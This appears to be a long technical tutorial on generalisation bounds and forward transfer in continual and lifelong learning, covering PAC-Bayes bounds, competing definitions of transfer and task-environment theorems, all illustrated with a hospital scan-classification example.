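# Generalisation and Forward-Transfer Bounds in Continual and Lifelong Learning

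## Learning a sequence of tasks, and what a generalisation bound promises

Continual learning, or lifelong learning, is the area of machine learning that studies models that learn several tasks in sequence. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, traces the field to 1989, when researchers found that a neural network can overwrite old knowledge as it learns new material. In the 1990s, others added the wider aim that earlier learning should make later learning easier. This gain is usually called forward transfer, though researchers disagree about how to measure it. Learning theory approaches the subject through generalisation bounds, which are theorems that give an upper limit on a model's error on unseen data.

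### Tasks, samples and risk

Suppose a company runs a program that classifies chest CT scans as "COVID-19" or "normal", and a new hospital joins every month. Scanners, imaging protocols and patients differ between hospitals. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo, 2026) points out that such differences can make a model from one hospital fail at another. *Stable-Drift* (2025) uses almost exactly this set-up, training a classifier with these two labels on one hospital's scans and then fine-tuning it on a second hospital's.

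In learning theory, a task is a probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels. Here each hospital is a task, with scans as inputs and diagnoses as labels. Nobody knows the distribution, and the learner sees only m labelled scans drawn from it. Two hospitals with the same diagnostic question still count as two tasks, because their scans come from different distributions.

The risk of a classifier h on a task, written R(h), is its expected loss on fresh data from that task. The empirical risk, R̂(h), is its average loss on the sample. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, R(h) is the long-run error rate and R̂(h) is the share of the m scans that h gets wrong. The risk matters to patients, but we can compute only the empirical risk.

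### The simplest bound

The simplest generalisation bound applies when the m scans are an independent random sample from the hospital. With high probability, every classifier on a fixed list then has a risk no larger than its empirical risk plus a penalty. The penalty increases with the length of the list and shrinks as the sample grows. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives this bound from two standard inequalities.

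Take first a single classifier h, fixed before anyone looks at the scans. Its empirical risk is an average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the mean of each is R(h). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays: for any t > 0, the expected value of exp(tm[R(h) − R̂(h)]) is at most exp(mt²/8). Markov's inequality turns this into a statement about probability, and the best choice of t, which is 4s, gives

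Pr[ R(h) > R̂(h) + s ] ≤ exp(−2ms²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a failure probability δ and solving for s gives a penalty of √(ln(1/δ) / 2m), which is 0.039 for 1,000 scans and δ = 0.05.

Training breaks the condition that h was fixed in advance, since a learner picks its classifier precisely because it did well on these scans. With 100 mediocre classifiers on the list, one may look good by luck. The union bound takes care of this. The probability that at least one of N events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any of N classifiers exceeds its empirical risk by more than s is at most N·exp(−2ms²). Solving again for s gives the finite-class bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, for all N classifiers h,

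R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(N/δ) / 2m ).

In Alquier's worked example there are 100 classifiers, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, and the best classifier gets 26% of the sample wrong. The penalty is just under 0.062, so the risk is at most 0.322. The penalty depends on the number of classifiers, N, through a logarithm, so a million classifiers would raise it only to 0.092. Halving the penalty takes four times as much data, and a penalty of 0.03 would need about 4,200 samples. For a hospital with only 50 labelled scans the penalty is 0.276, which is the reason to seek help from earlier hospitals.

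The probability in "with probability at least 1 − δ" is over the random draw of the sample. If the hospital could collect its 1,000 scans over and over, the inequality would fail in at most 5% of the collections. This probability does not apply to any single patient's diagnosis. The bound is also "uniform over hypotheses", where a hypothesis is a candidate predictor. In all the other collections, the inequality holds for all 100 classifiers at once, so the guarantee covers the learner's choice however it searches the list.

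Alquier calls this an empirical bound because everything on its right-hand side is computable and the result works as a certificate. An oracle bound instead limits the excess risk, which is the learner's risk minus the lowest risk attainable on the task. Applying the argument above to deviations in both directions shows that the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample has a risk within 2√(ln(2N/δ) / 2m) of the lowest on the list, or 0.129 in the example.

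A generalisation bound can be true but too loose to be useful. Alquier considers a small network with 100 hidden units, 10,000 input pixels and weights that can only be +1 or −1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. With 10,000 training images and no training errors, the formula bounds the error rate at 5.89 (the tutorial prints 13.58, an arithmetical slip). Since an error rate can never exceed 1, such a bound is called "vacuous". A million images would lower the bound to 0.59, which is formally informative but still worse than tossing a coin.

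### Priors, posteriors and the PAC-Bayes bound

The finite-class bound works "without favouring any particular parameter configuration", in the words of the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025). A learner with experience does have favourites. Let it give each classifier a weight P(h) before it sees the new sample, with the weights adding up to 1, and let the union bound allot to h the share P(h)·δ of the permitted failure probability. The penalty for h becomes

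√( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m ).

For the hospital with 50 scans and 100 candidates, equal weights give the earlier penalty of 0.276. Giving half the weight to one favourite lowers its penalty to 0.192 and raises the penalty for each of the other 99 to only 0.288, so a good guess lowers the penalty much more than a bad guess raises it.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) places this weighted union bound at the origin of PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which extends the idea to infinitely many classifiers. The predictor is now randomised: for each scan it draws a classifier from a distribution Q and uses that one. Two distributions matter. The prior P is the weighting before the data, and the posterior Q is the weighting the learner adopts after seeing them. Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong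 Learning*, give a standard single-task version: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q,

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2] / (2m − 1) ),

where R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the risk and empirical risk averaged over classifiers drawn from Q.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far the learner has moved from its prior. It is the average, over classifiers drawn from Q, of the logarithm of Q(h)/P(h). It is zero when Q equals P, and infinite if Q puts weight on classifiers that have zero weight under P. When P spreads its weight evenly over 100 classifiers and Q puts all its weight on one, the divergence is ln 100, the same as the earlier list-length term. The more general bound has a larger penalty, which for 1,000 scans is 0.091 instead of 0.062.

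The prior P must not depend on the sample in the bound. Q need not come from P by Bayes' rule, even though it is called the posterior, and the training algorithm may ignore P altogether. The bound still holds with a poor prior, but it is loose.

For neural networks, P and Q are often Gaussian distributions over the weights. If both have variance σ² in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Alquier centres the prior at zero, but the same formula holds for any centre, because applying the same invertible transformation to both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes, and a shift is such a transformation. One can therefore centre the prior on the weights learned at earlier hospitals. The divergence in the new hospital's bound then measures only how far the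 weights move from there, so earlier tasks can affect the guarantee for a later one.

With a well-chosen prior, these bounds can be informative even for very large models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful bounds for billion-parameter language models they had fine-tuned on problems with checkable answers. Their prior favours updates with a short description, so they compressed the updates drastically. In four domains, including mathematics and programming, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the accuracy the fine-tuned models achieved.

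### Four ways to set the problem

The same scans from several hospitals can pose quite different problems, depending on which tasks count towards the score, when the data arrive, what the learner may store, and whether old tasks return. In the table, the row on lifelong learning follows *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (Wang, Zhang and Vinayak, 2025), and the scoring of continual learning follows *Structuring Relations Among Learning Paradigms via Protocol–Objective–Resource Reductions* (Su, Wang and Chang, 2026).

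| Setting | Tasks that count | When data arrive | What the learner may store | Do old tasks return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | The T training tasks | All together | Everything | They never leave |
| Meta-learning (learning to learn) | A new task, after brief training on it | Earlier tasks together, then a small sample of the new one | Everything from earlier tasks | No |
| Lifelong learning | Each task, when the learner finishes it | One task at a time | Its current model and a memory that grows more slowly than T | No |
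| Continual learning | All tasks at the end, and forgetting | One task at a time | Its current state, perhaps with some stored examples | Yes |

In the hospital example, a multi-task learner pools scans from twelve hospitals to classify scans at those same hospitals, while a meta-learner pools them to prepare for a thirteenth. A lifelong learner produces a working classifier each month and isn't scored on earlier months again. A continual learner must still classify January's scans correctly in December, so its score includes forgetting, the rise in risk on an earlier task that later training causes.

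Multi-task learning and meta-learning usually belong to the offline setting, in which the data from all earlier tasks are available together before the new task arrives. The lower two rows of the table belong to the sequential setting, in which tasks arrive one at a time and the learner keeps only its current state and perhaps a limited memory. This storage limit matters because a learner without it could keep all the data and train a separate model for every task, as Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. The learner's state need not be network weights. Narayanan and colleagues freeze their model before the stream begins and let it adapt through a growing store of examples, and *Continual Learning Exam* tests agents that update notes and skills around a frozen language model.

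How the learner is scored matters just as much. Su and colleagues prove that a stricter score can raise the amount of data a learner needs even when nothing else changes. In their toy problem, a learner must find the labels of q inputs from random examples, with a failure probability of 1/8. 2q examples are enough to learn the label of one particular input, but learning all q labels takes at least (q/4)·ln q examples, so the ratio between the two requirements grows without limit as q increases. A theorem about performance on the latest task therefore can't replace one about performance on all tasks.

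The names "lifelong" and "continual" don't reliably show which setting a paper studies, so a theorem's assumptions are a safer guide than its title. Pentina and Lampert use "lifelong learning" for what the table lists as meta-learning. *Prospective Learning* (2024) treats lifelong and continual learning as one subject and includes good performance on old tasks in its goal. Wang and colleagues use "continual" only for sequences in which old tasks can reappear. In reinforcement learning, Pan and colleagues find that the two words are often interchangeable, but that work labelled "lifelong" mostly stresses fast adaptation and work labelled "continual" stresses forgetting.

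### Why a bound for one task does not reach the next

The bounds derived so far all assume that the sample and the future data come from the same distribution. Suppose January's hospital images its COVID-19 patients on one scanner and everybody else on another. A classifier that only recognises the scanner will have low risk there, and January's bound will correctly certify this. At February's hospital, which has only one scanner, the same classifier is useless. January's bound still holds, but nothing in January's sample could have ruled out this failure.

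Labelled scans from February's hospital would be enough to bound the classifier's error there. Zhu and colleagues likewise note that their guarantee for language models extends to a different distribution once labelled data from it are available. Since the model does not depend on those new data, the bound needs no complexity term, and only the single-classifier penalty remains. For 50 scans that penalty is 0.173, against 0.276 for a learner that starts with 100 equally plausible candidates. Experience can thus reduce the penalty by about 0.1 in this example. But it cannot ensure that the favoured classifier makes few errors on February's scans, and if the classifier makes many, the smaller penalty is of little use.

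A guarantee about February's scans, made before they arrive, needs an assumption about how the tasks are related. Pentina and Lampert state this explicitly and assume that all tasks are independent draws from one "task environment", a fixed probability distribution over tasks. Wang and colleagues let an adversary choose the sequence, but assume that a single representation, a feature map common to all tasks, supports an optimal classifier for each of them. In their main analysis, they also assume that the inputs have the same distribution in every task, and say that with some care the results extend to inputs that differ in well-behaved ways. That extension would be the first thing to check for hospitals with different scanners.

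## What "forward transfer" means and what a bound on it must show

In the hospital example, experience lowered the penalty in the bound for February's scans by about 0.1. That doesn't show whether the experienced classifier makes fewer mistakes in February than a new one would. Researchers use "forward transfer" for at least six quantities, and only some of them would show this.

### Six quantities with one name

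Write A(i, j) for a model's test accuracy on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to i. A widely used definition comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They take the model's accuracy on each task just before it trains on that task, and subtract b(j), the accuracy of a randomly initialised model:

FWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [A(j−1, j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2, …, T.

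This is a "zero-shot" measure, since the model has not been trained on any examples of task j. It makes sense when the model's outputs mean the same thing in every task, as "COVID-19" and "normal" do in every hospital. When each task has its own output layer, as in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments on the CIFAR-100 photographs, the measure makes less sense, because the next task's output layer still has random weights before training and accuracy stays near chance however good the shared features are. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected little forward transfer of this kind when the only information the model gets about each task is its number.

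*Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the 2017 formula. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on malware analysis, and *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) keep the name but average the scores on all future tasks without subtracting a reference score. The second paper calls the result an absolute score. A model that guesses at random between two equally common classes would get 0.5 if accuracy were averaged this way. Adel's survey *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) repeats the 2017 formula but describes the reference model as one that has already trained on task j. On that reading, the measure compares a learner that has not seen the task with one that has, so it will usually be negative.

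A second definition waits until both learners have trained. A scratch learner starts from a fresh model and sees only the new task's data. If s(j) is its accuracy on task j, the gain is

G = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [A(j, j) − s(j)], summed over j = 2, …, T.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) uses this formula for robots. The formula is the closest to the everyday idea that earlier learning should help later learning. From here on, "forward transfer" means this gain unless another definition is named.

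The gain depends on how good the scratch learner is, so that learner should have the same number of samples, the same kind of model and a similar amount of training as the continual learner. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), the scratch references trained on a reduced budget and reconstructed the images poorly, which made them easy to beat on voxel-by-voxel error. Three continually trained models beat them on three measures of that error but were slightly worse on structural similarity, a measure of how well image structure survives.

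One can also average the gain over all of training. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, define "transfer efficiency" as the scratch learner's average error while it trains on a task, minus the average error of a learner that also trains on data from all earlier tasks. Both make the same number of updates with the same batch size. Fast early progress by the second learner raises this measure, so its sign can depend on how long the task lasts.

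A third definition tests the features alone. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, freeze the features after task j, train a temporary linear classifier on r examples per class from task j + 1, and record its test accuracy, P(j, j+1). Their measure is the average

F = 1/(T − 1) · Σ P(j, j+1), summed over j = 1, …, T − 1.

Their reason is that many continual learners restrict their updates to protect old tasks, so a learner could do badly on a new task even if its features suit the task well. (They describe the 2017 measure as one taken after training on the new task, but its formula uses the accuracy before that training.) Their average subtracts no baseline, so it can rank methods on the same tasks but can't show that any of them benefited from earlier tasks. Showing that would require training the same linear classifier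 on the features of an untrained network and subtracting its accuracy.

The fourth quantity is transfer risk, which Pentina and Lampert use for tasks drawn at random from an environment. Let K stand for the knowledge carried over. Then

R_transfer(K) = E_task E_sample [ R(predictor trained on the sample with K) ],

where the outer average is over new tasks and the inner one over samples of size m from each. In their work K is a distribution over priors, and the formula also averages over a prior drawn from it. In Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, K is a feature map. Despite its name, transfer risk contains no comparison with a scratch learner. It can be low simply because the tasks are easy.

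A fifth definition measures transfer as the number of samples saved in reaching a target error ε. If the scratch learner needs m_s(ε) samples and the experienced learner needs m_c(ε), the saving is m_s(ε) − m_c(ε). Some papers count training time instead. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) compares how quickly the experienced learner and the scratch learner learn the final task. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) divides the number of passes through the data needed for 90% accuracy on a first task by the number needed on a second. This compares the model with its own earlier performance, so an easier second task would look like transfer.

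The sixth is the starting score on the next task distribution. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, subtract an agent's final success rate on one distribution of tasks from its first success rate on the next. In the notation above, with success rates in place of accuracies, this "transfer gap" is

Δ(j) = A(j−1, j) − A(j−1, j−1).

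A value near zero means that the agent keeps performing at the level it had reached. This measure also doesn't compare the agent with a learner trained from scratch, and an agent that never learns anything can have a gap of exactly zero.

### The measures can disagree

Suppose two learners, A and B, are about to train on scans from February's hospital, where the two labels are equally common. The scores below are invented. An untrained model gets 50% of the scans right. A learner trained from scratch reaches 75% accuracy after 35 labelled scans, 80% after 45 and 82% after 50. Learner A starts with an output layer that suits February's scans fairly well, but its features are hard to improve. Learner B starts with good features and a misleading output layer.

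| Measure | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, minus an untrained model's | 0.65 − 0.50 = +0.15 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Accuracy after 50 scans, minus the scratch learner's | 0.78 − 0.82 = −0.04 | 0.88 − 0.82 = +0.06 |
| Scans saved in reaching 75% | 35 − 20 = +15 | 35 − 25 = +10 |
| Scans saved in reaching 80% | 45 − 60 = −15 | 45 − 30 = +15 |
| Starting score, minus final score in January | 0.65 − 0.90 = −0.25 | 0.40 − 0.90 = −0.50 |
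| Few-shot accuracy on frozen features | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Risk after 50 scans (averaged over tasks, this is transfer risk) | 0.22 | 0.12 |

By the 2017 definition, A shows positive transfer and B shows negative transfer. After 50 scans, the signs are reversed. For A, the number of scans saved also changes sign when the target rises from 75% to 80%, because A starts ahead and later falls behind. All of these numbers are correct, but a theorem about one row implies little about the others.

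### Why an upper bound does not prove transfer

Let R_c be the risk of the learner with carried-over knowledge and R_s the risk of the scratch learner, both after training on m samples of the new task. Forward transfer, in units of risk, is R_s − R_c. Suppose one theorem shows that R_c is at most 0.20 and another that R_s is at most 0.30. Both bounds would still hold if R_c were 0.20 and R_s were 0.10, in which case experience would have doubled the risk. The 0.10 gap between the bounds therefore doesn't show that experience helps. The bound of 0.30 may be high only because nobody has proved a tighter one.

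To prove transfer we need a lower bound on the scratch learner's risk. If R_s ≥ L and R_c ≤ U, then

R_s − R_c ≥ L − U.

With L = 0.25 and U = 0.20, experience lowers the risk by at least 0.05. If each bound fails with probability at most δ, then by the union bound both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

In an experiment, the lower bound is easy to get. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so a test set limits how far a trained classifier's true risk can lie above or below its test error. With 1,000 test scans, if the scratch classifier's test error exceeds the other's by more than 0.086, we can be 95% confident that its true risk is higher too. This applies only to the two classifiers tested, on one task. To guarantee transfer in advance, we have to prove that learning from scratch must perform poorly, which is usually the harder half of the proof.

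Many papers leave it out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer*, define forward transfer as accuracy with past knowledge minus accuracy without it, which is the right comparison. Their theorem on forward transfer, however, bounds the risk of a single predictor h on a new task t through its risk on an old task i:

R_t(h) ≤ R_i(h) + (distance between the two data distributions) + (disagreement between the two labelling rules).

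They conclude that negative transfer disappears if and only if the last two terms are zero. This doesn't follow, because the inequality doesn't include the scratch learner's risk. Suppose the tasks are identical and h has a risk of 0.20 on both. The two terms are then zero, but a scratch learner with plenty of new data might reach 0.10. Conversely, if R_i(h) is 0.05 and the two terms add 0.10, h has a risk of at most 0.15 on the new task, which would still be positive transfer if the scratch learner's risk were 0.30.

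### A proof with both halves

Maurer and colleagues supply the missing half for a simple family of tasks. Inputs are random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Each task is defined by a plane through the sphere's centre, and the learner must predict which side of the plane a point lies on. The direction perpendicular to the plane therefore determines the task. All these directions lie in one unknown k-dimensional subspace, with k much smaller than d. A learner that has found the subspace need search only k dimensions for a new task's direction, while a learner starting from scratch must search all d.

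Their lower bound applies to scratch learners that respect rotation: if someone rotates all the inputs, the learner's answer rotates with them. For m < d, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled inputs, such a learner's error rate on every task of this kind is at least

(1/π) · [ √((d − m)/d) − √(ln(1/δ)/d) ].

The m samples span at most m of the d dimensions. A learner whose guess rotates with the data cannot favour any direction outside that span, so its guess must lie inside it. When m is much smaller than d, the true direction lies mostly outside the span, so the angle between it and the guess is large. The error rate is that angle divided by π, so it can't be small, and the bound on it approaches 1/π, or about 0.32.

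For a learner that first finds a subspace from T earlier tasks with m samples each, Maurer and colleagues give an upper bound on the transfer risk:

√( 5.01 · [ k√(d/T) + √(k/m) ] ) + √( 8 ln(4/δ) / T ).

The paper prints 2.51 instead of 5.01, an arithmetical error. Take k = 2, d = 100,000, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The scratch learner's error rate is then at least 0.300, while the upper bound on the experienced learner's error rate falls towards 0.266 as T grows. The theorem proves forward transfer once this upper bound is below 0.300, which takes about 27 billion earlier tasks with these constants. The result therefore establishes that transfer occurs in this setting, but does not give a realistic estimate of how much experience it needs.

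The lower bound also applies only to learners that respect rotation. These include all kernel methods, such as support vector machines, but not the Lasso, which favours solutions with many zero weights. If the true directions had many zeros, a scratch learner using the Lasso might do much better than the lower bound allows. Maurer and colleagues reply that only learners that respect rotation make sense when nothing known about the problem singles out particular coordinates.

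The paper also compares its upper bound with the standard upper bound for learning each task separately. With very many tasks, the ratio of the two is √(k/d). This suggests when shared features should help most, but like the example with 0.20 and 0.30, it compares only upper bounds, so it can't prove that they help, as the result with the lower bound does.

### How well studied is forward transfer?

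Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, call forward transfer "better explored" than forgetting and say that several bounds on it exist. A year later, Wang, Zhang and Vinayak called theoretical understanding of the lifelong setting "relatively limited". These remarks are compatible because they concern different quantities.

Friedman and Meir define transfer loss as the risk on the task that the learner has just trained on. The single-task PAC-Bayes bound already covers this risk, however the tasks are related, with what the learner carries over from earlier tasks as the prior. Such bounds are easier to obtain than bounds on forgetting, because forgetting concerns an old task whose data the learner may no longer have. But earlier tasks may not have contributed to a low risk on the latest one, since twelve learners trained from scratch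 on 1,000 scans each could all achieve low risk.

Wang, Zhang and Vinayak want to save samples over a whole sequence of tasks. Their learner must reach an excess risk of at most ε on all T tasks simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, and they count every sample it requests. Past learning helps only if this total is smaller than the total needed to learn each task from scratch. They describe the theory of multi-task learning and meta-learning as extensive, but name just two close predecessors for their own setting, both of which assume labels without noise. So there can be many bounds on the risk of the latest task even though few cover the samples saved over a sequence.

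Even Wang, Zhang and Vinayak infer the saving by comparing two upper bounds. Their sample total for learners that start from scratch comes from a theorem on how many samples are enough, and those learners might need fewer. A full proof of savings would need a lower bound on the number of samples that learning from scratch requires.

### What the new data supply and what the past supplies

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, start from a different question: how much is there for the past to contribute? They split the learning of the current task into two parts:

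current-task learning = contribution of the target data + contribution of the past.

The target data are the new task's own labelled examples, and their number is fixed. The second part is what they call forward transfer, which they explicitly distinguish from the zero-shot measure of 2017. Nobody can observe it directly, because training on old and new data together produces a single model with a single score. They therefore also train a model on the target data alone and take the difference between the two scores, so forward transfer is again the gain over a learner trained from scratch.

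What they add is a measure of the room for improvement. If S(m) is the scratch learner's accuracy with m examples, its "headroom" is

headroom(m) = S(10m) − S(m),

the improvement that ten times as much target data would bring. On a widely used suite of 15 tasks, this was only 0.02 on average for a small language model, so hardly any method could have shown much transfer there. They also convert gains into labels. In one arithmetic task with ten labelled examples, adding well-chosen old data raised accuracy by 0.066, about as much as ten more labelled examples would have done.

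Meng and colleagues assume that headroom, as they measure it, is a ceiling on transfer, but old tasks could in principle teach something that even ten times the target data would not. A closely related ceiling must hold, which is the scratch learner's excess risk. R_s − R_c can never exceed it because no learner's risk can be lower than the lowest attainable. An upper bound on the scratch learner's excess risk therefore limits transfer, although it cannot prove that transfer occurs. With 1,000 scans and 100 candidate classifiers, this bound was 0.129, so with probability at least 95% no history can improve on the scratch learner by more than that, if both learners choose from the same list. With 50 scans, the limit rises to 0.576.

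### Four questions to ask of a theorem

The definitions and the comparator argument lead to four questions about any theorem on forward transfer. The half-space result of Maurer and colleagues illustrates each one.

1. Which quantity does it bound? It may be the risk before or after training on the new task, an average over random tasks, or a number of samples. The half-space result bounds transfer risk, which is an average, so experience could still hurt on some tasks.

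2. What is the comparator? A proof of transfer needs a scratch learner with the same data from the new task and a lower bound on its risk. It also matters whether that lower bound covers every possible learner or only some. In the half-space result it covers those that respect rotation.

3. What does it assume about the sequence? Tasks may be independent draws from an environment, may depend on one another, or may come in an order that an adversary chooses. The theorem must also say what they have in common. Here they are independent draws, and all their directions lie in one subspace.

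4. Which data can the learner use? It may have all earlier samples at once, a limited memory or only its current model. In the half-space result it has all T samples together, so the proof of transfer holds only for the offline setting.

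## Tasks drawn independently from one fixed environment: the offline case

The half-space result belongs to a theory that treats tasks much as ordinary learning theory treats samples. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) introduced the theory's central idea, the task environment. The learner receives T tasks drawn independently from this environment, with m labelled samples from each, and must prepare for one more task drawn from it. The hospital example would fit this setting only if the hospitals that have already joined were a random sample of those that might join, and the company had all their scans at once.

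### How tasks share the cost of a representation

Baxter's learner chooses a set of classifiers, then picks one from that set for each task. In his main application, each set contains every classifier that can be formed by adding a simple prediction layer to one feature map, so choosing the set means choosing the map. He scores a map by the lowest risk any prediction layer on top of it attains on a task, averaged over tasks in the environment. This score can't exceed the transfer risk, because it leaves out the error from training the layer on a finite sample.

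A finite version, which needs only the inequalities from the single-hospital bound, shows where the saving comes from. Suppose there are M candidate feature maps and N candidate prediction layers. For T hospitals, the learner picks one map and T layers, so it chooses among M·N^T combinations. Hoeffding's inequality for the average of all Tm losses, with a union bound over the combinations, gives a penalty of

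√( [ (ln M)/T + ln N + ln(1/δ)/T ] / 2m )

on the average risk at those T hospitals. The map's cost, ln M, has T in its denominator because all the hospitals share the map. The layer's cost, ln N, doesn't, because every hospital needs its own layer.

A new hospital brings a second penalty. For any given map, the lowest attainable risk varies from hospital to hospital, and the T hospitals supply T independent draws of this number. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the M maps then give

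√( [ ln M + ln(1/δ) ] / 2T ),

which doesn't contain m at all. The table uses a million maps, 100 layers, 50 scans per hospital and δ = 0.05 for each penalty.

| Earlier hospitals, T | Penalty at those hospitals | Extra penalty for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.463 | 2.899 |
| 12 | 0.245 | 0.837 |
| 100 | 0.218 | 0.290 |
| 10,000 | 0.215 | 0.029 |

With twelve hospitals, the first penalty is already close to its floor of 0.215 but the second is still 0.837, so the company knows a good deal about those twelve but almost nothing about a thirteenth. Once it can trust the map, a new hospital with 50 scans chooses among 100 layers instead of 100 million classifiers, which lowers the penalty for that choice from 0.463 to 0.276.

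Baxter's theorem has the same structure but allows infinitely many maps. He measures their variety by covering numbers, which count how many functions it takes to approximate every member of a class to a given accuracy. For a neural feature map with W weights and k outputs, these amounts of data are enough, up to constant factors, to ensure that no map's score exceeds its average training loss by more than ε:

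T ≥ (1/ε²) · [ W ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ) ],

m ≥ (1/ε²) · [ (k + 1 + W/T) ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)/T ].

With W = 10,000 weights and k = 10 features, the factor k + 1 + W/T is 10,011 for one task, 111 for 100 tasks and 12 for 10,000 tasks. On a new task, the learner trains only the prediction layer, which takes on the order of k samples for a fixed ε.

A learner that satisfies the first condition has at least on the order of W/ε² tasks, which makes W/T so small that further sharing saves almost nothing. Sharing therefore matters mostly for performance on the T training tasks, which doesn't require the first condition. For Boolean feature maps, Baxter also proves a lower bound on m of the same form as his upper bound. At T = 1 the lower bound applies to a learner that starts from scratch, so for these maps the saving on the training tasks is real, at least in the worst case.

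The constants in the general theorem are large. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 130,000 tasks even when the learner has only one set of classifiers available. If we knew the lowest attainable risk on each task, Hoeffding's inequality would require 150. Baxter also uses Markov's inequality to limit how many new tasks can have high risk. If the average lowest risk is at most 0.05, no more than a quarter of tasks can have a lowest risk of 0.20 or above.

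### Pentina and Lampert's theorem, step by step

Pentina and Lampert bring the task environment into PAC-Bayes theory. The prior P for one task may depend on other tasks, so they learn it from those tasks. Before any task arrives, the learner fixes a hyperprior H₀, a distribution over priors. After T tasks it adopts a hyperposterior H₁, another distribution over priors, which can give more weight to priors that worked well on the earlier tasks. For a new task, it draws a prior P from H₁ and runs a fixed training algorithm that turns P and the new sample into a posterior Q.

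The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every hyperposterior H₁,

R_transfer(H₁) ≤ R̂(H₁) + (1/√T + 1/(T√m)) · KL(H₁‖H₀) + D/√m + c.

R̂(H₁) is the average empirical risk on the T tasks when the priors come from H₁. D is the average distance KL(Q‖P) that the training algorithm moves from prior to posterior on those tasks. The last term depends only on T, m and δ:

c = (1/√T) · [1/8 + ln(2/δ)] + (1/√m) · [1/8 + ln(2/δ)/T].

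The proof passes through an intermediate quantity, the average true risk on the T tasks already seen.

1. The first stage bounds the gap between the transfer risk and this intermediate risk. Each task counts, together with its sample, as a single observation, so there are only T observations however many samples each contains. The cost is (1/√T) · [KL(H₁‖H₀) + 1/8 + ln(2/δ)].

2. The second stage bounds the gap between the intermediate risk and the empirical risk. The tasks are now fixed and the randomness lies in all Tm samples. The cost is (1/(T√m)) · [KL(H₁‖H₀) + T·D + ln(2/δ)] + 1/(8√m).

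The bound for each stage fails with probability at most δ/2, so by the union bound both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Both stages use the same lemma. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap for predictors drawn from a distribution fixed in advance. A change of measure then extends this bound to the distribution the learner adopts, adding a term that depends on the KL divergence between the two distributions.

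As the number of tasks T goes to infinity with the number of samples per task m fixed, the complexity term KL(H₁‖H₀)/√T vanishes but D/√m remains, so knowing the environment perfectly doesn't remove the uncertainty within each task. If m goes to infinity with T fixed and small, D/√m vanishes and KL(H₁‖H₀)/√T remains.

For δ = 0.05, the constant c alone comes to the following.

| Tasks, T | m = 1,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
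|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.115 | 1.101 |
| 100 | 0.387 | 0.382 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.038 |

With twelve hospitals, the bound is vacuous before we add any training error or KL term. The number of tasks limits this bound more than the amount of data per task does. At T = 100, a thousand times as much data per task lowers c by only 0.005, while a hundred times as many tasks lowers it by 0.344. Learning the prior also increases the bound. If the hyperprior spreads its weight evenly over 100 candidate priors and the learner settles on one, KL(H₁‖H₀) is ln 100, which adds 0.46 at T = 100 and 0.046 at T = 10,000.

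Part of the 0.387 comes from the choice of a free parameter in the lemma, which Pentina and Lampert set to √T in the first stage. Setting it to √(8T ln(2/δ)), a value the learner can also fix in advance, would lower that stage's constant from 0.381 to 0.136 at T = 100 and shrink its KL term. The constant would still fall only as 1/√T, so the better choice doesn't remove the bottleneck.

Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023), in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, study tasks that share a k-dimensional representation. They find that when tasks are plentiful, k + 2 samples per task can be enough to learn the representation, even though that is too few to train an accurate classifier for any one of the tasks. Learning it with k + 1 samples per task is impossible.

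### Can more samples per task make up for fewer tasks?

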